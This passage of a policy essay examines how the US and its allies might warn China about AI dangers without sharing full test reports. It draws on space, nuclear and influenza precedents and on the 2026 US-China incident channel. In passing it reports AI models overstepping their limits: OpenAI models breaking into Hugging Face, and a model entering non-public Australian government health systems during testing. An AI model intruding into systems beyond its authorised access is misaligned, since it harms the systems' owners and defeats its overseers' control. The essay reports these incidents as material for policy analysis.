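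A decade of warnings did not create a regular exchange either. Breaking Defense's *China has reached out to US on orbital safety* (2024) reports that in April 2024 General Stephen Whiting, the head of U.S. Space Command, welcomed China's outreach after what American officers had called a troubling freeze in communication. He said he would still "love to have a regular path to share safety data". In February 2026 a new UN expert group met in Vienna to work out practical ways to share tracking information. American officials were still hoping for more openness from China, according to Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026).

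In 2025, China gave the US a warning in return. Its space agency told NASA that a Chinese and an American satellite would pass close to each other, asked NASA not to move its satellite and offered to move the Chinese one. A NASA official called this the first such approach, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*. China may have acted for practical reasons more than out of gratitude for earlier warnings. It was launching thousands of satellites for its own internet networks, so it had more to lose from a collision, and its tracking had probably improved enough for it to give a useful warning. A country that can't yet test AI models well may likewise be slow to reciprocate, because it has little useful information to share.

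Warning a rival is easier in space than in AI because a collision message gives a satellite's owner only the rough time and place that another object will pass. That information helps an attacker much less than the details of a software flaw would.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union some information about nuclear safety, although they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons stationed in NATO countries, where a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers might otherwise have used them. These locks prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon.

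In December of that year John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. He published the speech in 1963 as *Arms Restraint in Military Decisions*, so Soviet officials could read about the locks in an academic journal. He explained their purpose but did not publish the codes or the circuits.

American officials had a selfish reason to be open about locks on nuclear weapons. A missile launched by a Soviet officer without permission would kill Americans, so better locks on Soviet warheads made the United States safer. Knowing that American weapons had locks could also make Soviet leaders less afraid of an accidental attack and less likely to strike first in a panic. The speech gave away very little, because understanding the idea of a lock doesn't help anyone get past the one on another country's missile.

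The disclosure's effect on Soviet practice is uncertain. The Soviet Union fitted its own locks, but its leaders already kept their warheads under strict central control and might have wanted such devices anyway. The two governments went further on September 30, 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war.

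None of this required the United States to treat the Soviet Union as an ally. Since 1958 the United States had shared weapon designs with Britain under a separate agreement, which stayed closed to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government could hardly have expected to join that agreement, but it could still learn about safeguards and receive warnings of accidents.

A later attempt with China did not last as long. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s to protect nuclear material from theft, but the exchange collapsed at the end of the decade after members of Congress accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Experts from rival laboratories can help each other with safety, but their governments may later see their meetings as opportunities for spying.

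Some AI safety information resembles the idea of a lock, such as advice on how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. The United States would gain if Chinese companies protected their strongest models from criminals. But many safety findings describe attacks, and the American decision of 1962 is a poor precedent for sharing those.

### Influenza samples

Indonesia's dispute over bird flu was an unusual case of exclusion, because the country that felt shut out had the virus samples everyone else needed. Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's main centres, which were in rich countries at the time of the dispute, study the samples and choose strains for vaccines that companies produce.

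By early 2007, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in almost any other country. The government then stopped sending virus samples after its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without the country's consent. Indonesia had no assurance that it could buy enough doses in a pandemic.

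WHO told governments about outbreaks, and Indonesian doctors knew more than most about this one, so Indonesia had enough warning. But it lacked a share of the products. Some of the data had also been closed. In 2006 the Italian virologist Ilaria Capua refused to put a bird flu sequence into a restricted database that only about 15 laboratories could use, and published it instead.

Indonesia made every country less safe, including itself, when it withheld its samples, because scientists abroad could not properly check whether the virus was starting to spread more easily between people or whether existing vaccines would still work. This risk gave other governments a strong reason to negotiate. Talks began within months and lasted four years, which was a long time to leave such a gap in pandemic defences.

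In May 2011 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, a manufacturer that receives them must sign a contract with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine or reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network that shares the samples also together pay half of its annual running costs.

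The framework gave Indonesia much of what it had asked for, and it is the best example here of an aggrieved government succeeding by withholding something. But Indonesia did not have to persuade anyone that its virus mattered, and most countries outside the AI institutes' network have nothing comparable to withhold. Kenya's knowledge of Swahili helped the members test models, but they could have continued without it.

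### Research on exclusive organisations

The political scientist Christina Davis examined the membership rules of more than 300 international organisations in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) and found that many of them work like social clubs. Their charters set vague conditions for entry and let existing members decide, so governments can admit friends and keep out rivals without breaking any rule.

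Davis and Tyler Pratt tested the idea statistically in *The Forces of Attraction* (2021). They studied which countries joined 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014, and compared how shared security interests and economic interests such as trade affected membership. Countries with similar foreign policies were more likely to belong to the same organisation, even when its official business was economic. Governments seem to value these organisations partly because of who the other members are.

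The AI institutes' network fits this pattern fairly well, since most of its members are American allies. Kenya and Singapore are exceptions, though both have friendly relations with the United States. If friendship normally decides who gets in, a Chinese official would have good reason to doubt a member who said China was absent only because it lacked a suitable institute.

It is harder to tell whether excluded states then set up rival organisations. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane compared several cases of dissatisfied governments challenging an existing institution. Some governments began working through another institution, and some created a new one. Many were members of the institution they were challenging, so they were unhappy with its policies rather than excluded from it.

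Pratt found something similar in *Angling for Influence* (2021), a study of development banks founded since 1944. Governments were more likely to create a new bank when their votes in an existing one had fallen behind their economic power. Countries' power may change for reasons that also make them want new banks, so Pratt used the votes that the World Bank's founders had handed out in 1944 to help isolate the effect of this gap.

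China's own record contains both motives. It proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, when it already belonged to the World Bank but had fewer votes than its economy might justify. By contrast, it built its own space station after years outside the international one. Beijing approved a plan for a station in 1992, Congress barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China in 2011, and the first part of the station reached orbit in 2021. The project therefore did not begin as a response to the ban.

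These studies suggest that admitting a country but giving it little influence may not stop it from founding its own institution. China could join the AI institutes' network, find that American officials still chose the tests, and want the World AI Cooperation Organization just as much. The studies explain which countries join institutions and which build new ones, but none measured how much exclusion changed officials' beliefs about the members' intentions, so they offer only indirect evidence about suspicion.

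### Warnings and the power to retaliate

The cases differ most usefully in whether outsiders still heard about dangers to themselves and whether they had something valuable to withhold.

| Case | Warnings to outsiders | What outsiders could withhold | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's program, 2025 | Continued, with less time and detail | Flaws that Chinese researchers find | Made no known change; the 2021 rules already limited sharing |
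| Huawei and FIRST, 2019 | Patches continued, but Huawei lost access through the forum | Huawei's knowledge of attacks on its equipment | No known retaliation |
| Collision warnings | Continued, at first by a slow route | News of planned movements by Chinese satellites | Asked for a direct route, and much later sent a warning back |
| Nuclear locks | General information, then agreed notice of accidents from 1971 | News of Soviet accidents | Signed a mutual agreement |
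| Influenza | Continued, but with no promise of vaccines | Virus samples | Withheld them until other governments negotiated |

Warnings seem to have preserved some contact on space and nuclear safety even when relations were bad, but they did not produce trust by themselves. China stopped communicating about orbital safety for a time while American warnings were available, and Soviet leaders remained deeply suspicious of the United States after 1971. The cases are few and uneven, and none includes a proven instance of a withheld warning, the most damaging event in the belief model.

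Indonesia retaliated even though it was still receiving warnings, because it wanted vaccines and had the means to demand them. Its case is the main exception to any simple rule that warnings prevent retaliation. China's complaints about chips and fair treatment are similar in that warnings alone would not settle them.

China also has more to withhold in AI than most excluded states. Its companies can delay their next open models or keep them closed, and Moonshot's hosting already limited how the British and American institutes could test Kimi K3. Beijing could keep quiet about an accident at a Chinese laboratory. Its 2021 rules already stop Chinese researchers from telling foreign agencies about undisclosed flaws in network products, and these may include flaws found by AI models. If China withheld such information, the allies would have to wait for warnings about risks to their own hospitals.

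## Ways to share with allies and still inform those left out

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The agreement does not affect what the United States shares with its allies. Britain could still receive a full test report on a dangerous model while China received a short warning or nothing. Governments could also inform outsiders through public summaries, warnings about particular dangers, and several slower, less direct routes.

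### The September agreement

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Chinese state media mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

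Beijing accepted within a week. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments published almost identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China expected the next exchange in November, and the White House expected it "by November". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and calls the one-page Chinese statement "light on details".

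Bessent later said that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The receiving government would learn that something had gone wrong and perhaps what to do about it, while the sender could keep its test reports, methods and working attacks to itself. An alert line like this would cost very little to run.

The most obvious use of informing excluded states is to prevent an accident from looking like an attack. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing would have needed to hear quickly that nobody in Washington had ordered it. They might not have believed the message, but they could have checked it against what they saw on their own network.

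### What counts as an incident, and who answers

By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

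An incident in June shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting. During internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the same thing had happened to a Chinese health agency, the damage would have been slight, but an unexplained American intrusion would have looked a lot like spying. A threshold based only on damage would exclude such a case, so the governments would also need to report incidents that the other side could easily misread.

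Yuyuantantian, the Chinese state-media account that set conditions for talks in August, was more optimistic after the summit. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed questions for the Chinese and US governments to settle in November: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens if one of them fails to report. A penalty for failing to report would be hard to enforce, because a government could avoid it by hiding an accident well.

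The officials who answer an alert need both technical knowledge and authority, but few people in either country have both. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the experts who know the most about testing models often lack political authority, while the officials with authority can't evaluate a frontier model. At least nine American agencies and offices are involved, and none clearly leads.

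The US and Chinese governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, mainly about military uses, but did not continue them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but formal talks on AI did not resume until 2026. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cited the stalled Geneva talks as a reason to send technical experts along with senior officials.

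### The November talks

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing models before release, so Bessent may have been describing an American hope more than an agreed agenda.

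When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as calling this separate from the two countries' competition. The agreement is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but neither side explained how the other could check its compliance.

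Neither account mentions progress on the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue. On November 24, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as due that month. It is therefore unclear whether officials held the promised talks apart from the leaders' meeting. They have not published a threshold, a list of contacts or a procedure. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

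### A standing dialogue

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have proposed a more complete arrangement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would give it four functions, and the September agreement covers some of them better than others:

- **Shared definitions of risks and incidents:** The two governments have published none.
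- **Routine exchange of information on risks, incidents and domestic rules:** The new dialogue could do this, though its announced subject, "risks and benefits", is very broad.
- **Procedures for notifying each other of incidents:** The governments have agreed to have a channel but have not published any procedures.
- **Consultation and review after an incident:** They have announced nothing on this.

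The fourth function would do the most to reduce suspicion. After an attack on its hospitals, China could ask when the Americans first knew of the danger and why they had not called. The Americans could refuse to answer, but they would know in advance that China would ask.

Godek and Elmgren model their proposed dialogue on an agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both governments gain something useful from them. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. This would take more staff than a telephone line, and each government would have more meetings it could cancel during a dispute.

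Crisis lines between the United States and China have often failed when needed. Elmgren and Koh recount in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A military telephone link went unused when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. A call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent could do a great deal of damage in that time.

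They therefore recommend a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, with regular messages when there is no emergency so that the people on each side know each other. The State Department could run the American side with technical help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator. However, CAISI's successor also measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, so Chinese officials might suspect that its questions about an accident were also meant to gauge that gap.

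Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A test showing that a model could break into a hospital does not fit that definition, because nothing has happened yet. The channel might therefore exclude the warning that would do most to reduce suspicion. Abiri similarly criticizes the September agreement, arguing that an alert is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful model.

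### Public summaries of confidential findings

When allies share a confidential finding, they could publish a short summary of it. Such a summary might include:

- what kind of ability or failure the testers found, and how serious it is;
- when they found it;
- which governments have received the full report;
- what defenders should do;
- what sort of detail the testers have withheld.

The flaw, the attack and the methods for drawing out the model's skill would stay secret. American intelligence agencies already do something similar when they add a "tear line" to a report and, below it, a version that leaves out sources and methods so that more people may read it. If British testers wrote the public version along with the full one, American officials wouldn't need British consent for every sentence later.

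Chinese officials would at least know from the dates and the list of recipients how much of a head start the allies had, which they couldn't learn from test scores alone. They might not like it, but they would no longer have to imagine that it was bigger than it was.

The American and British report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a partial precedent. It disclosed that Britain was not publishing its biology findings. This disclosure revealed nothing dangerous. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026, which named no model, was less informative.

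Governments would have to check each summary for clues that could help attackers, and a company's contract might prevent them from naming its model. They might also publish summaries only of harmless findings, and an outsider would struggle to notice that others were missing. Publishing the total number of confidential findings shared each year would make such omissions easier to notice, though China would still have to trust the count.

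### Warnings to any state in danger

Allies could instead promise to warn any government whose own systems are in serious danger, whether or not it belongs to the channel. American intelligence agencies have had a similar written policy since 2015, a "duty to warn" people of any nationality about planned killings or kidnappings, with exceptions such as protecting sources.

In March 2024 the United States used this policy to warn Russia that extremists might attack a large gathering in Moscow. President Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. The United States had warned a hostile government without revealing its sources, but the warning did not prevent the attack and seems to have done little to increase Russian trust.

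A warning about AI could be easier to believe if the allies named a hospital product and a setting to change, because Chinese engineers could then test the warning themselves. The allies would withhold the attack code and the details of the model that found the flaw.

But naming the product may reveal more than it used to, because even models weaker than Fable 5 can find some of the same flaws. A Chinese intelligence officer who knew which part of a scanner's software to examine might find the weakness within hours using a good model. Allied officials should also assume that such an officer will read the warning, because the Ministry of State Security has access to reported flaws.

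A vaguer warning is safer for the sender but more disruptive for the recipient. Telling hospitals to disconnect their scanners from the internet reveals much less than naming a faulty component, but doctors might then have trouble sending images to specialists. After two or three such warnings with no visible attack, hospitals might stop complying. The allies would need to decide in advance how likely and how harmful an attack must be before they send a warning. The United States and China have already argued about such a threshold for warnings in space.

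### Places for Chinese researchers

As observers in the international network, Chinese experts would not receive its members' findings on weapons and hacking. But they could see that some of the work involves tasks such as translating test questions, which might make the remaining secrecy easier to accept.

Having an observer would not help with an urgent warning, such as one about a hospital, because officials could not wait for the next working group meeting to discuss it. The main risk is political, since a visit by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List, could easily provoke accusations of spying like those that ended the weapons laboratories' cooperation in the 1990s. Singapore has already worked with the academy and would probably find it easier to host than the United States would.

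Unofficial dialogues avoid some of these difficulties because the participants do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since 2019. It helped prepare the 2024 Geneva meeting, and in 2026 it contributed to a Brookings report on dangers from non-state actors, according to Tech Policy Press.

In spring 2026 three American researchers travelled to China to discuss the possible loss of control over AI systems. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, concluded that there was a basis for structured talks. As private citizens, they could explore the possibility of talks without committing the US government to anything.

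Such meetings can build a common vocabulary, and *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes them as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. But the participants usually don't have the secret findings, and those who do aren't allowed to discuss them. Governments can also read too much into what someone says there, as the White House may have done with the Chinese request for Mythos.

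### Singapore as a go-between

Singapore is well placed to pass messages between the two camps because its experts have worked with both. American officials who did not want to contact Beijing directly could ask Singapore to deliver a warning about a Chinese hospital system. Singapore is not publicly known to have done this for an AI finding.

The originating government could give Singapore the same limited warning it would otherwise send to China, without sending the full report. Singapore's experts might also check the warning before passing it on. A Chinese official who suspected an American trick might give their opinion some weight, although the experts would need access to the product or the model to offer more than a guess.

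Sending the warning through Singapore takes time, adds another place where the information could leak, and puts Singapore in an awkward position if the warning is wrong. It would also weaken the signal if the message doesn't reveal who supplied it, because Chinese officials can't tell whether Washington chose to protect their hospitals or Singapore persuaded it to. Naming the United States as the source would solve this, but then the Americans have less reason to use a go-between, except when the direct line isn't working. In 2022, a route through a third country might have been more useful than the military telephone link.

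### Scientific reports

Reports with contributors from many countries reveal the fewest secrets. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, gives everyone the same review of published research, so nobody has to disclose a secret finding. Its lead writer, Stephen Clare, told China Daily that the original aim was to build "a shared evidence base".

This is too slow for warnings, but it could help with definitions. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao and Sun work, suggests organising the official dialogue around the report's three broad categories of misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and risks to society as a whole. If both governments already use the same categories, they may find it easier to agree on what belongs in an alert, though they could still apply the categories very differently to a particular case.

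A report based on published research will also miss whatever the allies have kept secret. If Chinese scientists read that there is no public evidence of a danger, and later learn that British testers had found that danger months before, they may trust the next report less.

### Delivering the hospital warning

Suppose British testers discover that an unreleased American model can break into a hospital system used in Britain, the United States and China. They tell the system's manufacturer at once, but the repair takes two weeks. During that time, each design would do something different for Chinese hospitals.

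| Design | Would Chinese hospitals hear before the repair? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Probably not, unless the governments decide that a dangerous test result counts as an incident | That an accident or attack has happened |
| Standing risk and incident dialogue | Only if its notification procedures also cover flaws that nobody has exploited | The type of danger, and more in a later review |
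| Public summary | Yes, if it appears early and includes advice | The same clues to hospitals, criminals and rival developers |
| Direct danger warning | Yes | The product at risk, and that the allies have found a weakness in it |
| Observer place or unofficial dialogue | No, except by chance | Testing methods and general concerns |
| Singapore as go-between | Yes, perhaps a day or more later | The same as a direct warning, but to Singapore too |
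| Scientific report | No | Nothing that is not already public |

The best arrangement would combine three of these. British and American officials would agree on a few sentences naming the product and a temporary protective step. They would send this text to China's cyber response centre through the incident channel's contacts as soon as allied hospitals received the same advice. Once the manufacturer had released the repair, the allies would publish a summary with the dates of the discovery and each warning, so that China could see how long it had waited.

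Britain would still share the full report only with the Americans, and perhaps with Canada. Chinese officials would learn that an American model could break into this product, but that would be of little use to an attacker after the repair. They would also learn something about how good the model was, but developers sometimes announce that before a release, as OpenAI did with Astra.

For this to work, the United States and China would have to widen their definition of an incident, perhaps to include any test result that shows a serious and immediate danger to systems in the other country. Xiao's proposal for notifying each other about vulnerabilities is close to this, and Bessent's interest in exchanging testing practice suggests Washington doesn't object to discussing tests. But discussing how to test models in general is much easier than calling about a flaw in a particular scanner.

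### The case against warning a rival

The recipient can learn something about the sender from each warning. If the Americans warned China about one brand of hospital scanner and never about another, Chinese analysts might infer which products the allies had tested. Over several years, they could work out from the pattern which systems American intelligence cared about. If the NSA had been using the flaw to get into Chinese networks, the warning would also close off that route.

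The recipient might exploit the flaw before anyone repaired it, which is a serious danger when American hospitals run the same software. The warning should therefore contain a protective step and not a working attack. The allies could also wait until the repair was nearly ready, as Microsoft does when it gives some partners a few hours' notice. Each day they wait makes misuse less likely but leaves Chinese hospitals exposed.

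China might accept warnings and send none back, or take years to reciprocate, as it did in space. Under its 2021 rules on reporting flaws, Beijing would probably have to decide whether to reciprocate. Elmgren and Koh mention that some in Washington also worry China would demand concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal risks, because neither would then want to use the channel as leverage.

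Allies might also become more guarded. A British official who feared that Washington would pass findings to Beijing might leave out the most useful details or not send a report at all. Developers could likewise withhold information from the institutes. Originator control offers some protection, but asking for consent during an emergency could take too long. Agreeing beforehand on standard wording for warnings would reduce both problems. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the lack of any role for companies is an important gap in the American proposal. Companies will often be the first to know about an incident, but the proposal as announced gives them no part in reporting it.

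### Shared danger without trust

Experts disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that the substance of the talks would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao told the same newspaper that the notification mechanism required the two governments only to acknowledge that both were vulnerable, not to trust each other. Named contacts, a way to classify incidents and an emergency procedure would help the governments establish the facts early in a crisis.

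Sun's view fits a channel for simple warnings better than Chen's does. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents did not depend on trust either, and engineers can check a warning about a scanner themselves. Chen is more persuasive about wider exchanges, because neither government is likely to share its best testing methods or let the other examine an unreleased model while it expects to be cheated.

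McGlynn and Ding (2025) offer some evidence that China and the United States worry about similar things. They compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, including company policies, in the original languages and found strong overlap on some points and moderate overlap on others. It is easy to agree on paper, though, and Chinese and American officials could both fear cyberattacks while each side mainly fears attacks by the other.

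Safety talks with China can also serve American interests. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials argued such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This argument is a useful answer to critics in Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too. If they think the talks are mainly for gathering intelligence, they will send people who know little and will say little.

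A government that keeps a flaw secret can also hurt itself and its allies. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread worldwide using a leaked hacking tool that experts widely attribute to the NSA. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and also hit Chinese universities. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack shows how easily a weakness in one country's computers becomes a problem in another's, although a warning to Beijing would not have saved the British hospitals.

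Shared vulnerability is a weaker argument for warning an excluded state when only that state uses the software. If allied testers found a flaw in a system that only Chinese hospitals run, a warning would protect few people in Britain or America, and their intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the flaw secret so they could exploit it. But Chinese officials would have more reason to see good intentions in that warning than in one about a system everybody uses, because the allies would gain so little from giving it.
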